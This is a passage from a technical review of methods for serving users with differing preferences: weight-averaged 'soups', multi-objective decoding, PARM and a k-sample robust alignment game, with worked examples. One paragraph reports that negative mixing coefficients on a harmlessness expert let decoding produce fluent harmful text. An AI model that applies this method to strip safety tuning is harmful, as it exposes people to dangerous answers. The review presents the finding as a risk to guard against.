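Rame and colleagues are open about the fact that their method rests on two working hypotheses that they cannot prove in general. Write R_k(θ) for the average score on reward k of the model with parameters θ. The first hypothesis extends linear mode connectivity to several rewards. For every reward k and every choice of λ,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_NR_k(θ_N).

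If the brevity model scores 0.9 on brevity and the thoroughness model scores 0.1, an even mixture must score at least 0.5. This is a fairly low bar, because a provider could reach 0.5 without averaging weights, by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide which model answers. A user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards never gains from the coin toss, because one of the two models is at least as good for that user as any random choice between them. Averaging weights is therefore worthwhile only if the mixtures beat this bound by a good margin.

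The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the set of all averaged models is a *Pareto coverage set*, which means that for every model on the Pareto front, some averaged model gets the same score on every reward. The front depends on which models count as possible. Nobody knows the best scores that any training method could reach, so Rame and colleagues consider only models that the same training procedure can produce. They test the hypothesis by comparing soups with models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards.

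If the second hypothesis holds, some averaged model is optimal for any user whose reward is w₁R₁ + … + w_NR_N (Lemma 1). The best possible model for that user is on the Pareto front, because a model that scored higher on every reward the user cares about would also have a higher weighted sum. By the hypothesis, some averaged model matches the best model's scores. The lemma doesn't specify which λ to use, and it covers only weighted sums of rewards, without the penalty term in J.

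For a simplified case, the paper goes further. Suppose each reward falls off from its peak with the square of the distance, so that Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖², where ηᵢ says how steep the fall is. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

θ = (w₁η₁θ₁ + … + w_Nη_Nθ_N) / (w₁η₁ + … + w_Nη_N).

The best model is then exactly a weighted average of the trained models, but its coefficients are proportional to wᵢηᵢ rather than to wᵢ. If one reward falls off three times as steeply as the other, a user who cares equally about both needs a mixture with 75% weight on the model trained for the steeper reward and 25% on the other.

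In practice, a parameter may matter a lot for one reward and little for another, so the ideal mixture differs from parameter to parameter, while a soup uses the same λ for all of them. Rame and colleagues bound the cost of this for two rewards, still assuming quadratic rewards and no interaction between parameters. Let M be the largest ratio, over all parameters, between the steepness of one reward and that of the other. If each model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, a user with weights w and 1 − w loses at most

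w²(1 − w)²(M − 1)² / [w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M].

For a user who cares equally about both rewards, the even mixture scores 0.75, while the best possible model could score at most 0.78 if M is 2 and at most 0.92 if M is 10. Averaging is therefore safest when the rewards depend on the parameters in similar ways. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that it is likely to do worse when rewards are directly opposed.

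### The experiments of 2023

In the text experiments, Rame and colleagues trained adapters for LLaMA-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, rather than training all its parameters. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another scored faithfulness to the original. They trained one model on each reward, varied λ from 0 to 1, and compared the resulting curve of scores with the curve from several models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards. They measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, called the hypervolume, so lower is better. The units differ between tasks.

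| Task | Rewards | Rewarded soup | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | completeness, faithfulness | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | completeness, faithfulness | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | two measures of overlap with human captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Image generation | two aesthetic scores | better curve | worse curve |
| Simulated walking robot | speed, with and without a penalty on large movements | slightly worse | slightly better |

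The soup's area is 8% larger than direct training's on news summaries and about 1% smaller on Reddit summaries. These results suggest that soups come close to direct training, but they don't settle which is better. In the robot task, Rame and colleagues ran direct training only for an even mixture of the two rewards, and it scored slightly above the soup's curve. In image generation, mixing 10% or 20% of the second model into the first improved the score on the first model's own reward. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging also smooths out random variation between training runs, which would explain why soups sometimes beat direct training.

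The text experiments on answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a helpful assistant are weaker evidence about users who disagree, because their reward models differed in design but all scored whether an answer was adequate. Two such reward models probably agree much more often than a user who wants one sentence and a user who wants a plan.

The captioning experiments tested the method most thoroughly. Setting λ to the user's weights was close to optimal, as was choosing λ on held-out data. Averaged models also beat both trained models on some measures that neither was trained for, which suggests that soups can help users whose preferences are not weighted sums of the chosen rewards. Averaging the two models' predictions worked better than averaging their weights, but doubled the computation for each answer. When Rame and colleagues trained a third model on an even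 mixture of the two rewards and averaged it with the others, the curve improved. The two-model soup had therefore missed better models, so the second hypothesis does not strictly hold. They suggest that a provider with money for extra runs could train a few intermediate models and average between those, which would amount to making a soup from a small portfolio.

The soups still performed well when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and captions, though one might expect longer training to push the models' weights too far apart to average.

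They also compared how many training runs the two methods need. For users with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, they measured the average reward from a soup, which always takes two runs, and from the best of M directly trained models. Direct training needed many more than two runs to match the soup. But the comparison favours the soup, because the M models were picked at random from eleven evenly spaced mixtures. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, random portfolios did far worse than those PALM chose, so a provider that picks its training runs carefully should need fewer of them.

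In one example, the models summarized a news story about vigilantes in Malawi hunting supposed vampires. The model trained for completeness wrote that mobs had been killing suspects and that the UN and the US embassy had declared no-go zones. The model trained for faithfulness wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death", perhaps because a vague sentence contains little that can be wrong. Mixtures of the two mostly got shorter as the share of the second model rose. If averaging does the same for the sleep question, it could produce the medium-length answer C, which no set of preference weights ranks first. The factual claims also changed. Mixtures with 30% and 40% of the faithfulness model wrote that mobs had killed nine people, and the one with 70% wrote that mobs had arrested suspected vampires. A provider that checks only the two trained models would miss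 such changes.

### Personalized Soups

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses parameter averaging to serve users who choose their preferences from a menu. Each user chooses whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be concise or informative, and be friendly or unfriendly. These three choices give eight possible combinations.

Jang and colleagues trained six adapters, one per option, on top of Tulu-7B, an instruction-following version of LLaMA. For training data, they asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers according to a single option, such as which was more concise. They fitted reward models to GPT-4's choices and used reinforcement learning to fine-tune an adapter for each option. When a user picks three options, the system averages the three matching adapters. Six adapters can therefore serve any number of users, whereas some of the methods that Xie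 and colleagues survey train a separate adapter for each user and need data from each user.

Each user picks only one option per dimension, so the system never averages the concise adapter with the informative one. The experiment tests whether a model can be concise, expert and friendly at once, which is easier than finding a good compromise between two users who want opposite things. For the sleep question, the method in effect keeps a terse model and a thorough one and asks the user to choose.

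The obvious alternative is to put the user's three choices in the original model's prompt, with no training. Judges compared the two methods' answers on each dimension separately, and the method that won on more dimensions won the comparison. Leaving out ties, the soups won 55% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4. For the human judges, the paper reports 62.5% in its summary, but its detailed counts are 92 wins for the soups, 75 losses and 73 ties, which is also 55%. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Jang and colleagues also used the test prompts to decide which stage of training to keep, which may have given the trained models a small advantage over plain prompting.

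A stronger competitor was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's choices in its prompt. The soups beat this model 53% to 47% when GPT-4 was the judge, but lost 44% to 56% when people were. On quality alone, these results give little reason to choose the soups.

The soup is easier to extend than the single model. Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations from eight to 16. They retrained the single model on all 16 but only had to train two new adapters for the soup. GPT-4 then rated the soup's responses better 59% of the time. With ten dimensions of two options each, a provider would need 20 adapters, while the single model would have to learn 1,024 combinations. However, a single model might generalise to combinations missing from its training data, which the experiment did not test.

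The win rates measure only expertise, informativeness and style, so an answer can win while being wrong. Jang and colleagues print the soup's answers when asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The sassy, informative answer for a schoolchild included the claim that the ancient Greeks and Romans sent love letters by banana, and the concise, friendly one included advice not to be a "herhang goiter". A small model from 2023 could have written such things without any averaging. To check whether averaging damaged their news summaries, Rame and colleagues measured how predictable the text was to other language models, and the mixtures scored between the two trained models. This suggests that averaging did not make the writing less fluent, but it doesn't show whether the summaries were accurate.

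## How closely averaged models match separately trained ones

In 2023, Rame and colleagues found that soups came close to models trained directly on mixed rewards, but they could not prove that this would always happen. If developers train one model per reward under a KL penalty, they can exactly reconstruct the best policy for every set of preference weights by combining the models' probabilities. This differs from making a soup, which combines the models' parameters.

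### What the trained models determine

Call a model tuned for a single reward an *expert*. If the experts are perfectly trained, the best policy for a user with weights w averages the logarithms of their probabilities. That amounts to multiplying the probabilities themselves, each raised to the power of its weight:

π_w(y) = π₁(y)^w₁ · … · π_N(y)^w_N / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one.

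Suppose the sleep question has three possible answers: the short A, the long B and the medium-length C. The brevity expert returns them with probabilities (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) and the thoroughness expert with probabilities (0.05, 0.60, 0.35). For a user who cares equally about both rewards, A and B each get √(0.60 × 0.05), or about 0.17, and C gets 0.35. Dividing by the total gives about (0.25, 0.25, 0.50), so C, the compromise, is the most likely answer. If the provider instead sends the user to one expert at random, C's probability is only 0.35, and A and B have 0.325 each.

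The product gives C the highest probability because both experts return it fairly often, while each expert rarely returns the other's most likely answer. These probabilities arise if the base model returns the three answers equally often, β is 0.4, and C scores 0.78 on both rewards. If C scored only 0.4 on both rewards, the same calculation would give it 28%, less than A or B.

The formula assumes the same penalty strength for every reward. If expert i was trained with strength βᵢ and the provider wants strength β for the mixture, the exponent on that expert becomes wᵢβᵢ/β, and the base model's exponent is one minus the sum of the experts' exponents. A provider can therefore correct for unequal strengths, but must also run the base model.

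The penalty is essential. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four responses. The first scores 1 on one reward and −1 on the other, and the second does the reverse. Of the last two, one scores ½ on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, each expert always returns the response that scores 1 on its own reward. A user who weights the rewards equally would prefer the response that scores ½ on both, but the experts behave the same way whichever of the last two it is, so no method that uses only the experts, including soups, can reliably identify it.

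A weak penalty causes a milder version of the same problem. With β = 0.04 instead of 0.4, the brevity expert in the sleep example would return C about 0.4% of the time. A training run that almost never produces C probably won't learn C's probability accurately, and the product depends on that probability.

### Multiplying probabilities one word at a time

There are too many possible responses to compute the product over all of them, so Shi and colleagues approximate it with *multi-objective decoding* (MOD). At each step, every expert computes probabilities for the next word. MOD raises these to the powers w₁, …, w_N, multiplies them, and adds the word with the highest product to the response. Each word takes one forward pass through each of the N experts, while a soup needs only one in total. But the experts can have different architectures and starting points, as long as they split text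 into words and word fragments in the same way.

Working word by word only approximates multiplying the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose A opens with "Keep", while B and C both open with "First". Multiplying the experts' probabilities for the opening word and rescaling gives "First" a probability of 0.78. Doing the same for the rest of the response gives (0.22, 0.26, 0.52) for A, B and C, whereas the exact product gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). The error is small here, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding this way may hurt performance. MOD also always takes the highest-scoring word, so it would return C every time. They justify this by slightly changing the goal to finding the response with the highest probability under the base model among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold.

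Shi and colleagues bound the loss in value from using imperfectly trained experts. If each expert's log-probability for every response is within L of the ideal, and the KL divergence from the base model to each expert, real or ideal, is at most C, then the exact product of the real experts falls short of the best achievable value by at most 2e^C · L. This bound is useful only if L is small. Log-probabilities add up over the words in a response, so an error of 0.01 per word could grow to 3 over 300 words, which would make the guarantee useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

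The experiments are more encouraging. All of them use language models, most with seven billion parameters. On a helpful-assistant task with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than a soup's. That percentage, like PALM's, depends on where the reward scales set zero. MOD also beat soups for every pair of these rewards. Compared with models trained directly for each set of weights, MOD generally did better on Reddit summaries, but worse at balancing harmlessness with humour and slightly worse on a safety task.

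MOD can also combine models that can't be averaged because they differ in size. Shi and colleagues mixed a seven-billion-parameter model tuned for coding with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general answer quality. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With equal weights it scored 22.0, below the 26.2 of the weakest of the three models. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, however, the equal mixture beat all three. A provider therefore can't assume that a mixture's ability at a task will fall between the abilities of its parts.

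### Why averaging parameters can miss the product

Suppose part of a network computes a score by multiplying two parameters, q and k. One expert has q = 2 and k = 1, and another has q = 1 and k = 2, so both compute a score of 2. The averaged model has q = k = 1.5 and computes 2.25. If the experts are further apart, at (4, 1) and (1, 4), both compute 4 but the averaged model computes 6.25. Averaging the experts' scores instead of their parameters would have given the correct values, 2 and 4.

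Multiplications like this occur throughout a language model. Shi and colleagues point to self-attention, which relates words to one another by scoring pairs of them. Each score is the product of the outputs of two sets of parameters, so reversing the signs of both sets leaves every score unchanged. But averaging the original model with the reversed one sets both to zero, just as averaging (1, 1) with (−1, −1) gives (0, 0), which has a score of 0 where both models had 1. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much. Averaging LoRA adapters requires care for a related reason. Each adapter stores its change to the model as the product of two thin matrices, and averaging the matrices separately gives a different model from averaging the products.

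Shi and colleagues also prove that, under a KL penalty, there are networks and rewards for which no average of the experts' parameters is optimal. This rules out a general guarantee for soups but doesn't show how often or by how much they fail. Even where a suitable average exists, its coefficients may differ from the user's preference weights. Averaging parameters is equivalent to multiplying next-word probabilities in one case, when the experts differ only in a final linear layer, because averaging that layer averages the scores that determine the next word.

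The quadratic theory that Rame and colleagues offer in defence of soups avoids these difficulties by assuming that each reward has a single peak and that training reaches it. For two rewards, it gives each parameter j its own ideal share of the second expert,

λⱼ = w·η₂ⱼ / [(1 − w)·η₁ⱼ + w·η₂ⱼ],

where w is the user's weight on the second reward and η₁ⱼ and η₂ⱼ measure how steeply the two rewards fall as the parameter moves away from its best value. Consider a user who weights both rewards equally. For a parameter that matters ten times as much to the first reward, the ideal share of the second expert is 9%. For one that matters ten times as much to the second, it is 91%. A soup must use the same share for both.

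The soup's loss is a weighted sum of the squared gaps between the share it uses and each parameter's ideal share. Rame and colleagues bound this loss by limiting how spread out the ideal shares can be. They note that a more elaborate merging method could give each parameter its own share. But this would require estimating how steeply each reward falls for billions of parameters.

The quadratic rewards assumed by the theory are concave. If the theory holds, a soup can't do worse on average than tossing a coin to decide which expert answers, and experiments can check this.

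### Soups compared with individually tuned image models

*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly, with images instead of text. It uses Stable Diffusion v1.5, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. One expert was trained to match the prompt and the other to produce attractive images. At each step, Diffusion Blend applies a weighted average of the changes the two experts predict. This is the image counterpart of MOD. It is also an approximation, and Cheng and colleagues warn that it may fail if the KL penalty is very weak.

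They compared the blend with a soup of the same two experts and with a separate model tuned for each of three sets of weights. The table gives the weighted scores on 1,000 test prompts, calculated from their reported averages. The last column shows the score of the better of the two experts without mixing.

| Weight on matching the prompt | Base model | Soup | Blend | Individually tuned model | Better of the two experts |
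|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

For an evenly balanced user, the soup achieved about a quarter of the improvement over the base model that individual tuning did, while the blend achieved all of it. The soup also did worse than a coin toss between the experts, which would score 0.11 for matching the prompt and 0.15 for attractiveness. The even soup scored −0.12 and −0.04, and the soups at the other two weightings also fell below the coin toss on both scores. So the first of the two hypotheses behind soups, that they do at least as well as the coin toss, is false for these models.

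A different choice of coefficients would not have made the soup better than an unmixed expert for the evenly balanced user. The results cover three soups and the two unmixed experts, and one of the experts is the best of the five for that user. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues show, some soups drew the wrong object or left one out.

The last column also shows that even a good mixture helps only some users. Users with weights of 0.2 or 0.8 did about as well with an unmixed expert as with the blend, or slightly better. Mixing helped the user with the middle weight, whose score rose from 0.14 to 0.24. A provider with two experts therefore needs mixtures mainly for users who care about both rewards about equally, and a third trained model could serve those users instead.

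Cheng and colleagues were testing a rival to soups and trained these experts on only 25 prompts, but the soup also failed with a larger prompt set. With experts trained on 550 prompts and tested on 700 new ones, the even soup scored −0.09 for matching the prompt and 0.21 for attractiveness, while a coin toss would give about 0.04 and 0.42. The soup failed again on a larger image model, though that test used a single prompt. This small test doesn't support the suggestion, cited by Rame and colleagues, that bigger networks might be easier to average.

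Soups also did badly when the rewards conflicted strongly. Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompt-matching reward with one for images that compress into small files. That reward favours smooth pictures, while the attractiveness reward favours fine detail. With equal weights, the soup's average score was 0.16 and the blend's was 0.59. The compression expert alone scored 1.52 on compression and −0.40 on attractiveness, an average of 0.56. If those figures come from comparable prompts, a user who values both rewards equally would lose most of that average score by switching from the expert to the soup, and gain very little by switching to the blend. The comparison did not include a model tuned for equal weights, so it doesn't show how good a compromise was possible.

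Adding rewards made matters worse. The table shows the average improvement over the base model when every reward has equal weight.

| Number of rewards | Soup | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

These results seem to contradict the 2023 image experiment, in which a soup beat direct training, but the similarity of the rewards may explain the difference. Both rewards in that experiment were judgements of beauty. Rame and colleagues report in an appendix that soups did better the more similar the rewards were, and that results got worse when they added a reward inversely related to image quality. Captioning followed the same pattern. Soups clearly beat direct training for two closely related measures of overlap with human captions, but direct training won when one of the measures was METEOR, an outlier whose experts did worse on the other measures.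 Experts trained on opposed rewards probably end up with weights that are further apart, which makes averaging less accurate.

The evidence from language models is less damaging to soups. The soups of 2023 came within a few percent of direct training on summaries, and although MOD consistently beat soups, those soups did no worse than chance. But the 2023 summaries had to be complete and faithful, qualities that often go together. Soups would probably do worse when users' preferences are more sharply opposed, as they can be about length.

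Soups of language models can fail badly when the coefficients go outside the usual range. Shi and colleagues tried coefficients of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, a combination meant to produce a harmful model. The soup repeated a single word, while MOD produced fluent and harmful text. No legitimate user needs negative coefficients, but a provider using MOD must restrict the coefficients users can choose, because a user could otherwise turn an expert trained for safety into a source of dangerous answers.

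### Training a model to be mixed

If separately trained experts don't average well, developers can train for the mixtures. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, do this for language models without changing the main model. They train a smaller reward model that steers the main model's choice of each word. The probability of the next word is proportional to

π_base(word) · π_reward(word)^(1/β),

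where both models see the prompt and the response so far. An earlier method, GenARM, trains a separate reward model for each reward and multiplies in all their probabilities, each with exponent wᵢ/β. That is another version of the product formula, and with N rewards it has to run N + 1 models for every word. PARM runs two.

Lin and colleagues object that GenARM trains its reward models separately, so they may conflict when combined. Under the product formula, this objection would not hold if every reward model were perfect. In practice, the models' errors could compound, and training them together gives developers a chance to correct this.

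PARM's single reward model changes with the user's preference weights. Its adapter has the form B·W·A, where B and A are the two thin matrices of an ordinary LoRA adapter and W is a small square matrix between them. Part of W is the same for everyone, and a linear layer computes the rest from these weights. Because the layer is linear and the weights sum to one, the reward model's parameters for any user are exactly the weighted average of its parameters for users who each care about only one reward. PARM therefore averages parameters as a soup does, but Lin and colleagues train a single model for the whole range of weights, so training can improve the model for mixed preferences as well as for single rewards.

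PARM reportedly follows the requested weights more closely than earlier methods that leave the main model unchanged. A reward model with seven billion parameters could steer a main model with 65 billion, so a provider could offer different trade-offs without fine-tuning its largest model. Other researchers train one model to follow preference weights given in its prompt. Shi and colleagues object that nothing guarantees such a model will behave properly for weights it didn't see in training, and the same objection applies to PARM.

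### When averaging is a fair substitute

Averaging is most likely to work when developers fine-tune every expert from the same model, with a penalty strong enough to keep the experts close to it. There should also be few rewards, and training for one shouldn't badly damage performance on another. Soups of language models tuned for completeness and faithfulness roughly meet these conditions. When rewards directly conflict, a provider should assume that a soup will be worse than a separately tuned model until tests show otherwise.

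The tests need no further training. A provider can make an even mixture of two experts, score its answers on both rewards, and compare the results with the average of the experts' scores. If the mixture does worse, the provider would do better to choose an expert at random. The provider should also check whether users whose preferences fall between the two experts prefer the mixture to whichever expert suits them better, since a mixture that passes the first test can still fail this one.

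A soup that passes both tests is useful, but it may not match a separately trained model. To check, the provider has to train at least one model for the weights in question. An even mixture is a sensible first choice because the image soups fell furthest short there. If the trained model is much better, the provider can add it to the portfolio or include it in the soup, as Rame and colleagues did with captions. The provider can also multiply the experts' probabilities, though this requires running all of them for every word. Even then, as Kim and colleagues point out, a small portfolio of preset weights is useful because it leaves fewer mixtures to check.

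## The case for one model whose samples the user chooses among

A provider that offers separately tuned or averaged models has to match each user to a model before the model writes anything. If the provider instead shows k samples from one model, the user can choose among them, and nobody has to choose reward functions in advance, state preference weights or sort users into groups. Someone who likes C, the medium-length sleep answer, can pick it whenever it appears.

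The difficulty is ensuring that the samples include the answers users want. Cai and Zheng show that, for any population of users, a single policy exists whose samples come with a guarantee, and that no other way of offering k responses has a better guarantee in general.

### What the guarantee promises

A system that offers k responses achieves *(k, f(k))-robust alignment* if, for every prompt, its win rate against any single-response rival is at least f(k). A family of policies, one for each k, achieves *asymptotic universal alignment*, or *U-alignment*, if f(k) approaches one as k grows.

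A guarantee of 0.9 means that, whatever single response a rival offers, 90% of users on average will find something in the system's set that they like at least as much. Far fewer than 90% may see their favourite. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses and users' rankings are spread evenly over every possible order. If a system offers nine different responses, only one user in ten will prefer any given response outside the set to all nine, so the win rate is at least 90%. But only 0.9% of users will find their favourite among the nine, and the other users' favourites are spread evenly over the remaining 991 responses.

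The guarantee requires the system to include popular answers more often. If a share s of users have the same favourite, a rival that offers it wins all of those users whenever the system's set lacks it. A system with guarantee f must therefore include that answer with probability at least 1 − (1 − f)/s. With f = 0.9, the favourite of 40% of users must appear in at least three quarters of the sets, and the favourite of 20% in at least half, but the favourite of 10% or fewer might never appear.

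Cai and Zheng's guarantee covers every prompt but averages over users, so a user with unusual tastes could be among the unlucky 10% every time. Kim and colleagues' portfolios come with a guarantee for every set of preference weights, but only on average over prompts, so any user could still get poor responses to some prompts.

U-alignment alone is easy to achieve, so what matters is how quickly the win rate f(k) rises with the number of samples k. A policy that picks uniformly from all possible responses will eventually produce everyone's favourite. But if there are 1,000 responses and everyone agrees on the best one, nine random samples include it only 0.9% of the time, and the system needs about 2,300 samples to reach a win rate of 90%.

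### A game with k + 1 players

Cai and Zheng's main theorem is that for every k there is a policy whose k independent samples have a guaranteed win rate of k/(k+1). The guarantee is 50% with one sample, 75% with three, 90% with nine and 99% with 99. Each additional sample adds less to it, from about 17 percentage points for the second to about one for the ninth.

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players and a fixed prompt. Each player chooses a policy and draws one response from it. A random user then looks at all k + 1 responses, and a player scores a point if the user strictly prefers that player's response to every other. If the best response appears twice, nobody scores.

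The rules are the same for every player, and each player's expected score is linear in the probabilities of that player's own policy. A standard result in game theory then implies that the game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium, a policy π* such that, when everyone uses it, no player can raise their expected score by switching to another policy.

When everyone uses π*, the k + 1 responses are independent draws from the same distribution. Shuffling them among the players would not change their joint distribution, a property called exchangeability, so every player has the same chance of scoring. At most one player can score, so each player's chance is at most 1/(k+1).

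If one player switches to another policy, its chance of scoring is still at most 1/(k+1), because π* is an equilibrium. That player is in the same position as a rival facing k samples from π*. So whatever policy the rival uses, the user strictly prefers its response to all k samples with probability at most 1/(k+1). Otherwise, the user likes some sample at least as much as the rival's response, so the samples' win rate is at least k/(k+1).

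The shuffling argument holds for any policy, even a terrible one, but it only shows that k samples do well against one more sample from the same model. The k samples from the equilibrium policy also do well against a sample from any other model.

The argument requires only weak assumptions about users' preferences. It holds for fixed rankings and for Plackett–Luce choices, and Cai and Zheng also verify it for other noisy preferences, such as those where each response's score is normally distributed. The population of users can also differ from prompt to prompt, as it would if different people asked about tax and about sleep.

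### Why no method can promise more

The argument that limits a single response to about one half extends to k responses. With m possible responses and rankings spread evenly over every order, at least 1/(k+1) of users prefer any given response outside the system's set to everything in it. At least one response appears in the set with probability no more than k/m, and a rival that offers it holds the system's win rate to at most

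k/(k+1) · (1 + 1/m).

With nine samples and 1,000 possible responses, that is 90.09%. For Plackett–Luce preferences, the limit is exactly k/(k+1) when a user scores all responses equally.

This limit applies to every method of producing k responses, including showing one answer from each of k separately tuned models and letting the user choose. However, it is derived from a population with no shared tastes. If every user wants either A or B, a system that always shows both gives everyone their favourite with k = 2.

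### Two answers and two samples

The sleep question, where 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, illustrates the right policy. Assume now that ties are split at random. If a user's preferred answer appears n times in the system's set and once from the rival, the user picks one of the n + 1 copies at random, so the system wins with probability n/(n+1).

A system that always returns A, however many samples it draws, wins 60% of the time against a rival that returns B. Another system might draw two samples, each with a 0.8 probability of being A.

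| The system's pair | How often | Win rate if the rival returns B | Win rate if the rival returns A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 64% | 60% | 66.7% |
| A and B | 32% | 80% | 70% |
| B and B | 4% | 66.7% | 40% |
| Average | | 66.7% | 66.7% |

For example, when the system returns the pair A and B and the rival returns B, everyone who prefers A chooses the system. Those who prefer B see two copies of it and choose the system's copy half the time, so the system's win rate is 60% plus half of 40%, or 80%. Averaged over the pairs, the system wins exactly two thirds of the time against either answer, as the theorem guarantees for k = 2.

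The best mixture depends on k, the number of samples. With one sample, the system should always return A, which the majority prefers. The ideal probability of A falls to 80% with two samples, 68% with three, 64% with four and about 60% with nine, which is close to the population's own split. As the number of samples grows, it becomes better to represent everyone in proportion.

As with a single response, the policy with the best guaranteed win rate differs from the one that shows the most users their favourite. With two samples and an 80% chance of A, 72% of users see their favourite, compared with 60% if the system always returns A. Lowering the chance of A to 60% would raise this to 76% but cut the guaranteed win rate to 64%.

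The result also depends on how ties are counted. If they count as wins for the system, as in the game with k + 1 players, the best two-sample policy returns A 55% of the time and guarantees a win rate of 88%.

Meeting the guarantee doesn't always require variety. Cai and Zheng give an example in which a share k/(k+1) of users prefer A and the rest prefer B. A system that always returns A has a win rate of k/(k+1), which meets the guarantee but ignores the minority. The equilibrium policy sometimes returns B. With k = 2, two thirds of users prefer A, and the policy returns A about 59% of the time. A provider that cares about minorities should therefore aim for the equilibrium policy, not just any policy that meets the guarantee.

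### Why Nash learning gains little from extra samples

Nash learning from human feedback corresponds to the two-player game, so it is the right method when the user sees only one sample (k = 1). If most users prefer response A to each alternative, the only equilibrium is to return A every time, so any further samples are identical to the first.

Cai and Zheng show that Nash learning can gain almost nothing from repeated sampling. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, the Nash policy wins against B 51% of the time, whether the user sees one sample or 99. A policy trained for 99 samples would guarantee a 99% win rate.

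This is a worst case, and Nash learning does much better when no answer is a majority favourite. For the three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle (P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P), it returns each answer a third of the time. By symmetry, the same mixture is an equilibrium of the larger game for every k, so the Nash policy gets the full benefit of extra samples.

Ordinary preference training can also keep some of the benefit, depending on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The table shows the guaranteed win rate in the sleep example if the base model again returns A and B equally often and ties are split at random.

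| Policy | Probability of A | Two samples | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Preference training, β = 0.1 | 98% | 61% | 63% |
| Preference training, β = 0.5 | 69% | 66% | 87% |
| Best policy for that number of samples | 80% for two, 60% for nine | 67% | 90% |

Ordinary training comes close to the best possible guarantee when β = 0.5, but is hardly better than always returning A when β = 0.1. How much variety real models keep after training has to be measured.

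Adding players to the game preserves variety only if the scoring changes too. Cai and Zheng compare their game with the one in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, where a player's score is the average of its win rates against each of the others separately. If everyone else returns A, then B wins each of these comparisons with only 40% of users, so no player has a reason to switch from A. In Cai and Zheng's game, another A would tie with the rest and score nothing, while B would beat all of them at once with 40% of users. The equilibrium policy stays varied because a player gains nothing by repeating what the others offer.

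### Models that write all k responses together

The number k/(k+1) comes from voting theory. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Vetta and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which one player picks a committee of k candidates and the other picks a single candidate. The first player then pays a dollar for each voter who prefers the single candidate to every committee member. The first player's best strategy is to pick the committee at random from a distribution that voting theorists call a stable lottery.

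If we replace candidates with responses, the committee becomes a set of k responses that a model writes together. Cai and Zheng adapt earlier results to show that such a model can guarantee a win rate of k/(k+1). By the minimax theorem, each side in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss can guarantee the same result whether it commits to its strategy first or second. If the rival commits first, the model can reply with k independent draws from the rival's policy, and by exchangeability it wins at least k/(k+1) of the time. The model can therefore guarantee the same win rate when it commits first.

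This result is weaker than the main theorem because it doesn't show that ordinary sampling is enough. If each response has 100 possibilities, a model that writes four together has 100 million possible combinations. Standard training methods produce models that write one response at a time, and Cai and Zheng expect joint writing to be slower because the responses can't be generated in parallel. The two sides of the game also have different tasks, so developers would have to train two models against each other.

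For fixed rankings, the stronger result predates Cai and Zheng's paper. In *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025), Charikar, Tan and colleagues proved that k independent draws from a single distribution guarantee k/(k+1), with ties split at random as in the sleep example. If one sample beats the rival with probability x for a given user, at least one of k samples beats it with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k. Their proof uses the fact that this curve flattens as x rises, so blending several policies into one is at least as good as picking one of them at random and drawing all k samples from it. The minimax theorem then applies to ordinary policies too. Cai and Zheng extend the result to noisy preferences and connect it with the training of language models.

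A model that chooses its responses jointly, rather than drawing them independently, can still do better for particular populations. In an example from Charikar and colleagues, the candidates stand in a circle, and each voter starts at a different point and ranks them in clockwise order. A random committee of two candidates from opposite sides of the circle beats any rival about three quarters of the time. Two independent draws can guarantee only two thirds, because they sometimes land close together. The advantage grows with larger committees, and five evenly spaced candidates win about 90% of the time, as often as nine independent draws.

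In the sleep example, a model that always writes one A and one B shows every user their favourite and guarantees 70%, compared with 67% for independent samples. A provider could get the same result here from an ordinary model by discarding repeats and sampling again.

### Showing fewer samples than planned

Because the best policy depends on k, a provider has to decide before training how many samples to show. In a revised version of the paper, Cai and Zheng find that an equilibrium policy for k samples guarantees a win rate of at least min(k, l)/(k+1) when it is sampled l times instead. A policy tuned for four samples therefore guarantees a win rate of only 1/5 if the user sees one.

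Each extra sample raises the win rate by no more than the one before it, so the first of four samples contributes at least a quarter of their combined win rate. If four samples together achieve a win rate of 4/5, the first alone achieves at least 1/5.

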